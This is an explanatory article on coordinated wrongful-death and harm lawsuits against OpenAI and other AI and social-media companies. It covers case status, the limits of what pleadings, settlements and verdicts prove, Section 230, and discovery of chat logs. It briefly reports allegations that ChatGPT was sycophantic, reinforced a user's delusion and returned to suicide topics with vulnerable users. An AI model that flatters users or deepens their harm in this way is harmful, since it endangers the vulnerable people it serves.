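*OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 3 February 2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy had coordinated 12 California suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* along with suits over Joshua Enneking, Suzanne Adams and Allan Brooks. Murphy did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault. Focal News reported that by 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product.

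| Case | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine* and the other coordinated suits against OpenAI | Pending before Judge Schulman in San Francisco |
| Soelberg's estate v. OpenAI | Judge Seeborg allowed the case to continue in April 2026 |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Gavalas's father sued in March 2026 in federal court in northern California |
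| Florida State University suits against OpenAI | OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended claims |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Florida sued in June 2026 and the others on 14 October |
| Social media case against Meta and YouTube | A jury found both companies liable in March 2026, and the judge upheld the verdict in June |

*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the November request in the Florida State University cases. OpenAI argues that established law does not recognise the claims of the victims' families and survivors.

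According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the states' eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and Florida's suit raises similar concerns. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers usually has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, so Florida or Idaho could win such a claim without establishing that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Florida's suit also includes product-liability and failure-to-warn theories, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, and those would require more evidence about cause.

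### What a pleading, a settlement and a verdict prove

A complaint does not prove cause. A judge who denies a motion to dismiss decides only that the plaintiff could win if the alleged facts are true. The *Garcia* ruling is important because it lets other families make similar arguments, but when it was issued, nobody had tested whether the chatbot's messages caused Sewell Setzer's death.

No court tested the causal claim in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, because Character.AI and Google settled with her and other families in January 2026 without admitting liability. A company can reasonably settle a case it expects to win. If its lawyers see a 20% chance of losing $20 million and expect to spend $3 million on a trial, the trial would cost $7 million on average, so settling for $6 million would be cheaper. The company may pay even more to avoid bad publicity or handing over internal documents.

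A verdict is better evidence, because jurors have heard witnesses from both sides cross-examined. But it means only that they found the claim more likely true than not. If juries found for the plaintiff in ten cases, and each claim was 60% likely to be true, about four of those verdicts would be wrong.

The verdict against Meta and YouTube concerned harm to a minor. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn it, citing substantial evidence that design features of Instagram had harmed the minor "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". The ruling means that the jurors had enough evidence to reach their verdict, whether or not the judge would have reached it herself. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

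The distinction between design and content helped the plaintiff avoid Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Section 230 may matter less for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies, but design is also harder to separate from content. A jury can consider an endless feed separately from the posts in it, whereas a chatbot's sycophancy exists only in what it writes. Memory and constant availability are easier to treat as design, so families may find it easier to base claims on them, even if the chatbot's words did the most harm.

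Product-liability claims for psychological harm without a death may also fail if state law requires a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because the state's law requires such an injury. Brooks sued in California, so the ruling does not bind the court in his case, but someone in New York with a similar delusion might have no product-liability claim.

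### What discovery could reveal

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that shared discovery is one of the issues in the coordinated cases. For the Raines, the most useful records would be OpenAI's filter scores and reviews from when Adam was alive, which could show whether the company missed the danger or ignored it.

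Courts have already ordered OpenAI to hand over chat logs in other disputes. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government) reports that in April 2026 a woman obtained an order for copies of her former boyfriend's ChatGPT logs. She said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes a much larger order in a copyright case. OpenAI had offered 20 million logs without users' identifying details, then proposed to search them and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million.

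With such a sample from the same model, an expert could estimate how unusual ChatGPT's agreement with Brooks was, or how often it gave suicidal users a referral and then returned to the subject. Records of internal experiments might be even more useful. Software companies often test a new version on randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone. If OpenAI did so with GPT-4o, the results could show whether the version itself made people talk longer or rely on it more, though probably not whether it made them more likely to die.

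Discovery can also produce evidence for the defence. OpenAI has asked the Raines for a list of everyone who supervised Adam in his last five years. Those people might know about causes that do not appear in the chat log. OpenAI also asked for footage from his memorial services, a request the family's lawyer called despicable.

The public may see little of this material, because courts often restrict who can read private conversations and company documents, and a settlement usually ends discovery. If the coordinated cases settle, as *Garcia* did, OpenAI's records of what its filters detected may never become public.
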